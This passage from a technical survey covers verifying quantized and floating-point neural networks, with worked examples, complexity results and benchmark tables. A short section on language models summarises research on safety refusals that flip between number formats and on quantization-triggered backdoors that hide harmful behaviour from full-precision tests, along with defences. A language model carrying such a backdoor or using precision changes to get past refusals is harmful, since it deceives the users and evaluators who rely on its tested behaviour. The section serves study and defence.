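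Suppose a network's margin is 0.24a − 0.26b + 0.1, where the inputs a and b both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The smallest margin is 0.03, at a = 0.9 and b = 1.1, so a verifier can prove that the margin is positive throughout the region. Quantizing the two weights with s = 0.5, while leaving the bias unchanged, rounds 0.24/0.5 = 0.48 to 0 and −0.26/0.5 = −0.52 to −1. The margin becomes −0.5b + 0.1, which lies between −0.45 and −0.35, so the proved property fails at every input in the region.

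A step of 0.5 is coarse, but 4-bit integers run from −8 to 7, so a layer whose largest weight is 3.5 needs a step of that size. With a step of 1/128, which suits 8-bit integers and weights between −1 and 1, the two weights become about 0.242 and −0.258. The smallest margin is then about 0.034, and the property still holds.

How quantization affects a proof depends on which numbers the developer quantizes. Weights stay the same for every input, so the developer can round them once, before deployment. Quantizing only the weights produces an ordinary network with different weights, which an ordinary verifier can check from scratch. This network usually still computes in floating point, so the gap between real and rounded arithmetic remains.

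Activations, the values that one layer passes to the next, depend on the input, so the device must round them during every run. In a fully quantized network, each layer multiplies integers, adds up the products, scales the total back to the activation grid, rounds it and clamps it to the allowed range. A neuron's output therefore rises in steps as its weighted sum grows. Verifiers designed for ReLU, which has only two linear pieces, do not handle these steps.

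The accumulator, which holds the running total, needs more bits than the numbers it adds. Henzinger and colleagues calculate that a sum of n products of k-bit numbers fits in 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits. For 784 products of 8-bit numbers, that is 27 bits, so the usual 32-bit accumulator holds the total exactly and the summation order cannot change it. A later section discusses this property as a remedy. A 16-bit accumulator can overflow after three products, because 3 × 127 × 127 = 48,387 and the limit is 32,767.

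### More bits can make a property fail

A property that holds on a coarse grid can fail on a finer one, as in the example above. With s = 1, both weights round to 0 and the margin is 0.1 everywhere, so the property holds. With s = 0.5 it fails. With s = 0.25 the margin becomes 0.25a − 0.25b + 0.1, which is never below 0.05, so the property holds again. Correct proofs for the original network and for the versions with s = 1 and s = 0.25 would therefore not reveal the failure at s = 0.5.

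Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that rounding the activations can have the same effect. They built a network with one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. One fractional bit is enough to store its weights exactly, so only the activations change with the number format. The network is robust within a radius of 1 around the input 1.5 with one or three fractional bits, but not with two. Within a radius of 2 around the input 4.5, it is robust with two fractional bits, but not with one or three.

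They then measured how often this matters in a trained MNIST classifier with 890 neurons. They verified the original in real arithmetic and each quantized version exactly, for a radius of one or two brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the number of images in each group, out of the 244 test images for which every check finished.

| Bits | Both robust | Only the original robust | Only the quantized version robust | Neither robust |
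|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 or 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

At 6 bits, more than a quarter of the original network's certificates became false. Much of this is a loss of accuracy that ordinary testing would reveal, since the 6-bit network labelled only 73.4% of the unperturbed images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the original. At 10 bits, only one certificate was false, but measuring accuracy would not have revealed it, because the 10-bit network was slightly more accurate than the original, at 95.5%.

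Networks quantized with more bits are generally more robust, but not on every image. Giacobbe and colleagues found images on which the 7-bit network was robust and the 9-bit and 10-bit networks were not. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports similar reversals for safety properties of small networks. It suggests that those properties were already close to failing, which would explain why a small change in number format could determine whether they held.

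Quantization can affect properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores and calculated the largest possible difference in prediction between two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, although the average test error was almost the same (4.59 and 4.46 points).

### Verifying the quantized network itself

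The surest approach is to prove the property for the quantized network. Giacobbe and colleagues did this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. Their formula describes every multiplication, addition, shift and clamp bit by bit, and includes the condition that the network violates the property. If the solver shows that no values satisfy the formula, the property holds for the device's integer calculation. The formula has to use the device's rounding rule, because 2.7 becomes 2 on hardware that drops the fraction and 3 on hardware that rounds to nearest.

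Speed is the main difficulty. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote each long sum as a balanced tree of pairs instead of a chain, which is safe because grouping doesn't affect the total in exact integer addition. With this change, the median time per image was 18 minutes at 6 bits and about nine hours at 10 bits. Without it, even the best solver they tried exceeded the 16-hour limit per image on every network above 6 bits. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, the method worked at 6 bits, but every check at 7 bits or more timed out.

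Henzinger and colleagues shortened the formulas by using interval arithmetic to find the possible range of each neuron, then removing cases that could never occur and giving each variable only as many bits as it needed. On a 6-bit MNIST classifier with 52,650 parameters, the median solving time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, counting only the images that the solver finished. The solver finished all 99 images at a radius of 1, but only 54 of 97 at a radius of 4.

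Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. Verifying the original network is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly. Most researchers believe that some problems in PSPACE are harder than anything in NP, which suggests that quantized networks are fundamentally harder to verify.

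The result requires the property to be written in a logic that operates on individual bits, and the bit width to be part of the input, written in binary. The number one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but an input of that width has a million bits, so a counterexample can be far longer than the problem statement. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete if the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear inequalities, as they are for robustness against one competing class. It is also NP-complete with bit-level conditions if the network's weights are already stored at the chosen width.

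Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the quantized network, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer language for properties. Since the problem stays in NP with only one of these, the combination seems to be responsible. Quantization does not move the problem of verifying an 8-bit classifier's robustness into a harder complexity class. But these classes describe only how the worst case grows, and the staircase activations still make the fast methods for ReLU networks inefficient.

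Other exact methods, such as *QVIP* (2022), use integer linear programming. Debbas, Goubault and Putot still described the exact methods as computationally intensive and hard to scale in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (November 2026). They tested their own faster, approximate method on ACAS Xu networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

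A developer who has already verified the original network may be able to reuse that work. Differential verification bounds how far apart the outputs of two networks can be over a region of inputs. Write N for the original network and N̂ for the quantized one, and suppose that a verifier has proved a limit Eₖ for each class k:

|N̂(x)ₖ − N(x)ₖ| ≤ Eₖ for every x in the region.

By the same reasoning as for rounding errors, a certificate for N with predicted class i carries over to N̂ if, for every competing class j,

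N(x)ᵢ − N(x)ⱼ > Eᵢ + Eⱼ for every x in the region.

To check this, the developer needs both the certificate and the verifier's lower bound on the original margin. A direct bound on the change in the margin can replace Eᵢ + Eⱼ and is often smaller.

In the example with two weights, a quantization step of 1/128 changes the margin by at most 0.0048. The smallest original margin is 0.03, so the certificate still holds for the quantized network. More generally, rounding with step s moves each weight by at most s/2 in either direction, which changes the margin by at most 1.1s. Every step below about 0.027 is therefore safe.

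Bounding each network separately with an ordinary verifier and subtracting the results gives a loose bound on their difference. In the example, the original margin lies between 0.03 and 0.13, and the quantized margin, with a step of 1/128, lies between about 0.034 and 0.134. Subtracting these intervals allows a difference of up to 0.104, more than 20 times the true maximum, because it compares the two networks on different inputs. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) makes the same point about standard verifiers, and adds that differential methods give tighter bounds when the networks have the same structure and similar weights.

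Differential verifiers follow the difference from layer to layer. If x is an activation in the original network and x̂ the matching one in the quantized network, then

ŵx̂ − wx = ŵ(x̂ − x) + (ŵ − w)x.

The term ŵ(x̂ − x) passes on the difference from the previous layer, and (ŵ − w)x adds the effect of the changed weight. In a fully quantized network, rounding the new activation can add up to half a quantization step of further error.

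*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) applies this to networks with quantized weights and activations. It first propagates the differences, which is fast but approximate. If that fails to prove the required limit, it encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program, which is exact in theory but slower. The table shows how many of 150 claims the first stage proved for each MNIST network. Each claim states that quantization changes the predicted class's score by less than a given amount, between 1 and 8, for every image within three brightness levels of a test image.

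| Hidden layers | Separate bounds, 8 bits | Differences, 4 bits | Differences, 6 bits | Differences, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 64 | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 0 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 1 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

The largest network has 4,890 neurons, including inputs and outputs, and about four million parameters. At 8 bits, tracking the differences reduced the average width of its error interval from 226 to 6.2. Depth seems to matter more than width, since the method did much better with two layers of 512 neurons than with three layers of 100. Zhang and colleagues do not know how many, if any, of the unproved claims are false.

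These results do not show how many robustness certificates would still hold after quantization. Zhang and colleagues bound only the predicted class's score, but a certificate also depends on the competing scores. A limit of 8 would also be useless for a network with smaller margins.

Debbas and colleagues narrowed the error intervals further for small regions. They represent the possible values of each network as a zonotope, a shape described by a centre and a list of independent uncertainties, and treat rounding and clamping as a single operation. At a radius of about 0.012, their intervals on ACAS Xu had an average width of 1.4, compared with 8.5 for the fast stage of QEBVerif. At a radius of about 0.1, theirs were wider, at 706 compared with 435. Zhang and colleagues had tried to prove error limits between 0.05 and 0.4 on ACAS Xu, which require an interval no wider than 0.8.

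At a radius of 0.074, going from 6 to 10 bits made the grid 16 times finer but changed the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%, so quantization error does not explain the widest intervals. Because the method propagates the two networks separately, the bounds at large radii probably reflect the range of the networks' outputs more than the difference between them.

### Where these methods assume real arithmetic

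QEBVerif and the method of Debbas and colleagues treat the original network as a function on the real numbers but model the rounding and clamping in the quantized one. This is the right combination for a fully quantized network because an ordinary certificate also assumes real arithmetic, so the two proofs can be combined. The original network's floating-point rounding does not matter because the device never runs that network. The tools can still make rounding errors themselves, since QEBVerif, for example, uses float32 numbers and the solver Gurobi.

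Other methods assume real arithmetic in both networks. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) gives a formula that bounds the output difference caused by changed weights. The formula multiplies the change in each layer by the most that the other layers can magnify it, then adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier differential verifiers could likewise handle quantized weights but not quantized activations. These methods suit networks that store their weights as integers and compute in floating point, but they leave out the rounding in that computation. A certificate carried over this way needs a separate allowance for rounding before it applies to the running program.

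### Changes in the behaviour of language models

For language models, which are far larger than the networks in these experiments, the evidence comes from testing. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same model in two number formats and searched for harmful prompts that it refused in one format but complied with in the other. On four models with about seven billion parameters each, the search's average success rate was 84.0% for bfloat16 against float16, 83.4% for bfloat16 against 16-bit integers, and 99.5% for 16-bit against 8-bit integers.

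These figures do not measure how often users would see such a change, because the search deliberately looked for prompts that cause one. An automatic check of each answer's opening determined whether the model had complied, so some of the answers may not have been harmful. The results show that a refusal in a safety test may not hold in another number format, even when both formats are 16-bit and give nearly the same accuracy on ordinary tasks.

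### Many originals, one quantized network

Quantization discards information, so it makes many different networks identical. With s = 0.5, the margin 0.24a − 0.26b + 0.1 from the earlier example and the margin −0.2a − 0.7b + 0.1 both become −0.5b + 0.1. For inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, the first is always positive and the second always negative before quantization, but a device that quantizes them runs the same network for both. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests at full precision cannot certify the deployed model, since networks that behave differently in those tests can share one quantized version.

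Someone who supplies a model can exploit this. Several research groups have made models that pass tests at full precision and show harmful behaviour only after the user quantizes them. Dardini and colleagues made translation models that avoided a chosen type of error at full precision but made it in up to 85% of test cases after quantization. The test sentences were synthetic, so the effect may be weaker on real text. It also depended on the model and the quantization method, not just the number of bits. A user therefore has to test the model with the quantization method and settings that the final system will use.

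Defences have worked well in published tests. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, make a small correction to the weights before quantization, without retraining the model. On several image classifiers and language models, this nearly eliminated the harmful behaviour and kept ordinary accuracy high. Earlier defences adjust the rounding or correct the activations.

Yang and colleagues assume that the user's quantization software is trustworthy and always rounds the same way. Their correction does not address harmful behaviour that is already active at full precision. When examples of the harmful behaviour are available, the procedure uses them to help choose the strength of the correction, but a user who does not know what an attacker has hidden would have none. As with further training, any verification has to come after the correction.

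If quantization changes the weights by a small enough amount, the predicted class at a given input provably stays the same. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) use a Lipschitz constant L that limits how fast the scores can change as the weights change, with the input held fixed. If γ is the margin at that input, the predicted class can change only if the Euclidean norm of the weight changes is at least γ/(√2·L). Below that threshold, no hidden behaviour can change the class of that input.

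Rounding n weights to a grid with step s changes the weight vector by at most (s/2)√n in Euclidean norm. For a network with 52,650 parameters and γ = L = 1, the guarantee holds for steps below about 0.006. It covers a single input, so a user would have to repeat the calculation for each input and could not do so for a trigger that only the attacker knows. Evans and Tanner estimate L in their experiments, and an estimate that is too low would make the threshold too high.

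## Verifiers that account for floating-point execution

A few verifiers include the network's own rounding in the proof, so the certificate applies to the program that runs. In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that users who wanted sound results had few choices, and that is still true. These verifiers differ mainly in what they assume about execution. The developers of one family claim to cover every rounding mode and summation order. Another verifier covers every order but requires standard rounding, and some tools prove a property of a single program, operation by operation.

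### How DeepZ and DeepPoly widen their bounds

ERAN, a set of verifiers from ETH Zurich, includes DeepZ and DeepPoly, which both use bound propagation. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. They described it as sound for floating-point arithmetic, unlike two earlier verifiers that they name.

DeepPoly gives each neuron an interval and two linear expressions, one that its value never falls below and one that it never exceeds. An example from Singh and colleagues shows why the expressions help. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron applies ReLU to x₁ + x₂, another applies it to x₁ − x₂, and a third adds the two results. Each result can reach 2, so plain intervals allow a total of 4. DeepPoly instead uses the fact that max(0, t) never exceeds t/2 + 1 when t lies between −2 and 2. The total is therefore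 at most

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The true maximum is 2. Rewriting a bound in terms of earlier layers in this way is known as back-substitution.

The bound improves because the x₂ terms cancel, which rounding can disturb. Murray read the source code of GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for GPUs, to see how it allows for this. GPUPoly rounds every interval outward, which covers the verifier's own errors. To cover the network's errors, it also moves both ends of every product outward to the next floating-point number. In float32, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes an interval from about 0.49999997 to 0.50000006. The x₂ terms then leave a coefficient between −0.00000009 and 0.00000009, which raises the bound slightly above 3. In a deep network, back-substitution multiplies the widened coefficients by each layer's weights in turn and widens them again each time.

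In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) wrote their own GPU routines for GPUPoly because existing matrix libraries do not support interval arithmetic. They report proving the robustness of a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds.

### Is ERAN sound for deployed networks?

Müller and colleagues write that GPUPoly captures every possible result under different rounding modes and orders of execution. Murray calls ERAN the only other public verifier that is sound for floating-point execution and has handled networks of similar size. But in the tests by Szász and colleagues described earlier, DeepZ and DeepPoly certified nearly every image for two networks that can fail when deployed. One exploits the number format, and the other exploits the summation order.

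The number format explains the first result. GPUPoly accounts for rounding in whatever format it uses for its own analysis, and ERAN normally runs it in float64. Murray had to change ERAN's code to get a float32 certificate. A float64 certificate does not rule out misbehavior that occurs only in float32. This failure does not contradict the developers' claim, but it matters to anyone who verifies a network with ERAN's usual settings and then deploys it in float32.

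The second result contradicts the claim. Outward rounding covers a program that adds in the same order as the verifier, but Murray assumes without proof that it also covers other orders. The hard sum from the earlier tests, 512 ones followed by 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, is a counterexample. Suppose that a verifier adds from left to right in float32 and widens each product by one floating-point step, as GPUPoly does. The widened ones add up to at least 511.98, and including the two widened large numbers reduces this lower bound to 508. A program that starts with 2²⁴ loses all 512 ones to rounding and returns 0, an error too large for the widening to cover.

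Szász and colleagues tested DeepZ and DeepPoly but not GPUPoly, so the calculation for GPUPoly is inferred from its rounding rule. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the developers make, which is that ERAN accounts for rounding when the network uses the same floating-point format as the analysis and adds terms in the same order as the verifier. ERAN's wider intervals also cover some other orders, but not all.

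### Murray's certifier

Murray's certifier extends the Lipschitz check, which accepts an input x if its margin against every other class exceeds L·ε. Since the network has no useful Lipschitz constant when run in floating point, the certifier uses the constant L of the network in exact arithmetic and bounds the effect of rounding separately. It works through the layers in order, starting from an input that the floating-point format represents exactly.

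1. **Limit the size of the values.** No input in the region is longer than ‖x‖ + ε in Euclidean norm. Each layer can multiply this length by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix and then add at most the length of its list of biases.
2. **Rule out overflow.** The certifier adds the rounding error so far to the size limit and checks that no product or sum in the layer can exceed the largest number in the format. If one might, it refuses to certify.
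3. **Limit the rounding error.** Once overflow is impossible, the usual error rule applies. The recursion given earlier then limits the error that passes to the next layer, where the certifier repeats the three steps.

At the last layer, the calculation gives an allowance for how far rounding can move each margin. The certifier needs one allowance for x itself, Eₓ, and a slightly larger one for the whole region, E_region. The proof compares the computed margin m̂ with the exact margin m at x and at any other input x′ in the region:

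m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_region
m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·ε
m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − Eₓ.

The Lipschitz constant appears only in the middle line, which concerns the exact network. Together, the three lines show that the computed margin stays positive throughout the region if

m̂(x) > L·ε + Eₓ + E_region.

The certifier issues a certificate only if this holds for every competing class. With L = 2, ε = 0.3 and a margin of 0.7, the ordinary check passes with 0.1 to spare. The input would still pass with two rounding allowances of 0.03 each, which leave 0.04, but would fail with two of 0.06 each.

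### Does the theorem cover every summation order?

In the written analysis, Murray uses the worst-case bound on a weighted sum, which holds for any order and grouping of the additions. The proof that the Rocq proof assistant checked is narrower, because the library behind it always adds the terms one after another. The bound for other orders is a standard textbook result, so this gap in the machine-checked proof is minor.

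The certifier can therefore measure the margin on one machine while the network runs on another that adds in a different order. It uses the measurement only to bound the exact margin at x, and E_region covers every order of addition at every input in the region. A change of batch size that affects only this order cannot invalidate the certificate either.

However, both machines must use the same weights and number format and round each operation to the nearest representable number, as the IEEE standard prescribes. Murray writes that the bound covers any implementation of a weighted sum, but that claim is too broad if it includes Winograd's method or tensor cores. Murray leaves fused operations, hardware-specific kernels and low-precision accelerators to future work. An appendix extends the theorem to software that flushes tiny numbers to zero, but Rocq has not checked the extension.

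Rocq has also not checked the certifier itself, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. Murray tested its real-arithmetic part against the formally verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues and got identical results on three models. Murray developed both the proof and the program with generative AI. Rocq would catch an invalid step in the proof, but the Python code has no comparable check.

The theorem applies to fully connected networks whose activation functions do not round, such as ReLU. It excludes tanh, separate normalization layers and skip connections. Murray expects each of these to require one extra error term.

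### How many certificates it loses

Murray tested six networks in float32. HIGGS is a two-class particle-physics dataset, and the two EMNIST networks sort handwritten characters into 62 and 47 classes. The table gives the share of test inputs that the certifier accepted.

| Network | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
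| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

Covering every summation order removes about one certificate in 400 on MNIST, but more than half on CIFAR-10, where the inputs have large norms compared with the radius. Most of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates were probably true, since Murray's search for 8-bit counterexamples found none for the normally trained model. The loss comes from multiplying worst-case bounds through the layers, not from errors the network is known to make.

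Allowing for rounding also reduces the certified share more when layers are wider. On HIGGS, Murray varied the width of the five hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons. The reduction grew from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, while the share certified without allowing for rounding stayed near 82.5%.

The last column of the table shows how many certificates a developer can recover before deployment by running the same weights in float64. The actual float32 error at x is at most the distance between the float32 and float64 values in the last hidden layer, plus the tiny worst-case error of the float64 run. Using this bound in place of most of the worst-case allowance Eₓ raises the share of certified CIFAR-10 images from 18.90% to 30.14%.

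Measuring the rounding error at x does not show how large it is elsewhere in the region, but the float64 run also gives the norm of each layer's vector of values at x. The certifier adds to this norm the largest change that a perturbation of size ε could cause, plus the error of the float64 run. The resulting bound is usually much smaller than the one from step 1, which reduces E_region. This brings the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%, and on HIGGS the two measurements together recover about four-fifths of the loss.

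All versions take between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after preparation that takes seconds to a few minutes per network.

### Comparison with ERAN

Murray compared the certifier with GPUPoly on the five image networks. ERAN limits the change to each pixel separately, so Murray chose a limit that kept ERAN's region inside the certifier's Euclidean one. GPUPoly therefore had a smaller region to verify than the certifier did.

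GPUPoly's own float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. Much of this loss comes from running the analysis in float32. Murray therefore built a version more favourable to GPUPoly, which analyses in float64 and widens each product by the rounding error of float32. This version is not sound for float32 because it undercounts the errors from additions. The table shows the percentage of images that each tool certified and the network classified correctly. The column for Murray's certifier in float32 includes the float64 measurements.

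| Network | Murray, ignoring rounding | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, ignoring rounding | GPUPoly, favourable float32 version | GPUPoly, own float32 mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

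In the CIFAR-10 row, GPUPoly's detailed analysis certifies more images than the Lipschitz check when both ignore rounding, but far fewer when both allow for it. Murray attributes this reversal to where each tool adds its rounding allowance. GPUPoly widens every product, and the extra widths multiply through the layers that make its analysis precise. Murray's certifier tracks one error bound per layer and subtracts the resulting allowances from the margin.

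All five networks were trained to have small Lipschitz bounds, which helps Murray's certifier, so the comparison does not show that Lipschitz certificates are better for networks in general. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates to rounding.

In float16, Murray's certifier cannot handle CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, because it rejects any network with a layer for which nu is at least 1. It certified nothing on the other networks. The float16 version of GPUPoly also certified nothing, and on three of the five networks its bounds were too wide to determine the class of any unperturbed image.

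### Rounding in a mixed-integer program

FMIPVerify, which Shifu Yang and colleagues presented in 2024, extends mixed-integer verification to floating-point execution. According to Murray, it replaces rounded operations with intervals of real numbers that contain their results.

A simple version of this idea starts from the equation a = w·x + b for a neuron's weighted sum. If rounding can move the sum by at most e, the verifier replaces the equation with two constraints:

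w·x + b − e ≤ a ≤ w·x + b + e.

Both constraints are linear, so an ordinary solver can handle them alongside the usual encoding of ReLU. The constraints allow any error within the limits, including combinations that no real execution produces, so a counterexample may be a false alarm. A wider range for a can also leave more neurons that could be either on or off, which slows the search. The solver's own tolerances still require the safe bounds described earlier.

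FMIPVerify's developers tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. Murray describes the networks used in these tests as about a tenth the size of the ones in the table above, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters.

### Verifying a network as a C program

A verifier can avoid error bounds by analysing a program's exact sequence of operations. Manino, Farias and colleagues translated networks into C and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). The C code specifies the number format and the order of every addition, which an ONNX file leaves unspecified.

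One of their examples is the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). In real arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In float32, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 larger gives roughly 0.93749994, because the denominator rounds up. A tool that follows each floating-point operation can find this violation, whereas a verifier that assumes real arithmetic would prove that none exists.

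Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small verification problems, to measure how well software verifiers handle such code. The problems range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The stated property holds in 450 problems and fails in the other 462. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarm | Wrongly "safe" | No verdict |
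|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools solved 11% of the problems correctly and gave wrong verdicts on 3%. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste time but do not create false confidence. PeSCo gave ten wrong "safe" verdicts, all on networks that encode logic puzzles. These are more serious because each is a false certificate from a tool meant to model floating point exactly.

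Mathematical functions such as exponentials caused many of the errors. C leaves their exact results to the library, so a verifier must rely on assumptions about them unless it has the library's code. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code from the MUSL library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on the affected problems disappeared. With the same change, CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more verdicts, but most of these were wrong.

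Network size was a greater obstacle. The tools solved an average of 42% of the problems about single layers with 2 to 10 values, but fewer than 10% in every category of whole networks. ESBMC gave the most correct verdicts of the tools that made no mistakes. Manino and colleagues all help develop ESBMC, but they ran the competition version unchanged. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems about networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant, and 10 of those 16 involved the smallest networks, whose layers were four neurons wide. For wider networks, it found violations but never proved that a property holds.

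An earlier version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts because of an error in an unrelated part of the tool. Its developers discovered this only after Manino and colleagues released the first edition of their benchmark. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, ESBMC's wrong verdicts fell from ten to zero, but the number of problems it solved also fell, from 231 to 114.

Manino and colleagues also translated two sets of VNN-COMP problems from ONNX files to C programs and reran the counterexamples that other verifiers had found. For 206 of the 208 violated properties, at least one counterexample still worked in C. They could not check the "safe" verdicts this way, so the benchmark's answers for those problems still rely on verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

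A proof about C code no longer applies if the compiler fuses operations or the developer replaces the code with a faster GPU kernel.

### Coverage and tightness

For the hard sum, a software verifier that analyses a C program adding from left to right could prove that the result is exactly 512, but the proof would not apply to a kernel that starts with 2²⁴. The worst-case bound covers both programs but is too loose to show even that the result is positive.

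Accounting for software that flushes tiny numbers to zero would change almost no float32 verdicts. Accounting for every IEEE rounding mode would have a larger effect, because it doubles the unit roundoff and so roughly doubles both allowances in Murray's check. That would matter little on MNIST but a great deal on CIFAR-10, where rounding already takes up more of the margin than the perturbation does.

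A verifier can tighten the bounds by assuming a little more about execution, without specifying every operation. If a kernel always adds the 3,072 products of a CIFAR-10 neuron in a balanced tree of pairs, each product is rounded at most 13 times, including once in the multiplication. In float16, 13u is about 0.006, whereas the any-order bound gives no information. Murray names accumulating float16 products in float32 as another way to extend certification to low precision. In both cases, a certificate would hold only for kernels that add in the assumed way.

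For a small float32 network like the MNIST one, there is hardly any reason to assume a particular order, because covering every order has little drawback. The narrower assumptions are worth making for networks with large inputs and for 16-bit formats, where the any-order bound rejects most or all inputs.

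## Making the execution match the proof

Narrow assumptions about execution help only if the deployed system satisfies them. A developer can restrict how the network runs so that its execution matches the proof. The options range from fixing the order of addition to replacing floating point.

### One fixed order of addition

As shown earlier, interval arithmetic is practically sound for a program that adds in a fixed, known order. Szász and colleagues extend this to bound propagation in general, provided the verifier also follows the program's number format and rounding rule, but they did not build such a verifier.

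Plain interval arithmetic can follow a program one operation at a time. CROWN and DeepPoly cannot do this as easily, because back-substitution multiplies weight matrices together, which the running network never does. A verifier could still use these methods for the exact network and use the known order only to bound the rounding error. Kao and Wang used one such bound, which is u times the sum of the absolute values of all the running totals. For the earlier sum of 512 ones followed by 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, added from left to right in float32, this limits the error to about 1.01, compared with just over 1,000 for the bound that covers every order.

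The summation order must be known as well as fixed. Batch-invariant kernels give repeatable results, but their developers may not have documented how the kernels group the terms. Cordeiro and colleagues note that PyTorch and Keras let developers fix the choice of algorithm, while ONNX Runtime does not.

A developer can discover an undocumented summation order by experiment. The developer sets one term of the sum to a huge number M, another to −M and the rest to 1, with M so large that adding all the ones to it changes nothing. Any 1 added to M or −M before those two cancel is lost, so the result is the number of ones added afterwards. With the terms M, 1, −M and 1, adding from left to right gives 1, but adding in pairs gives 0. Repeating the test with M and −M in every pair of positions reveals the complete grouping if the kernel uses standard additions. The grouping found applies only to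 the matrix shape tested, because the library may choose a different kernel for another shape.

Running the network in exact arithmetic would make the order of the arithmetic operations irrelevant. Jia and Rinard point out that proofs from an exact solver would be valid only for such an implementation, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered one. The number of bits needed would also grow quickly. Multiplying two 24-bit significands can produce 48 bits, and each further layer can add another 24, so a value could need 264 bits or more after ten layers.

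### Integers and fixed point

Integer networks avoid this growth by rounding at a few specified places. Between those places the arithmetic is exact, so the order of addition does not affect the total if the accumulator is large enough.

When a running total overflows the accumulator, the result depends on the hardware. Most processors wrap around, so the final total is the same in any order. In an 8-bit accumulator, 100 + 100 − 100 passes through −56 and still ends at 100. Some hardware instead clamps an overflowing total to the largest value it can hold, which makes the order matter. The same sum then gives 127 − 100 = 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. A proof for an integer network must therefore either model the overflow rule or show that no running total can overflow.

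The step after the sum can also give different results on different machines. If the total is rescaled in floating point before rounding, one machine may get 41.4999999 and round down to 41, while another gets 41.5000001 and rounds up to 42. Fixed-point arithmetic prevents this. It stores each value as an integer times a fixed power of two, such as 2⁻¹⁶, so rescaling only requires shifting the bits and applying a stated rounding rule.

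Fixed point also gives a simple error bound. Suppose a neuron adds 784 products and stores its result in steps of 2⁻¹⁶. If it keeps each product in full and rounds only the total, the error is at most half a step, or 2⁻¹⁷. If it rounds each product first, the error is at most 784 times that, or about 0.006. Neither error depends on the order of addition. Szász and colleagues mention fixed point as an alternative that would allow practically sound verification. They cite 2023 work by Debasmita Lohar and colleagues, who quantize networks with a bounded rounding error.

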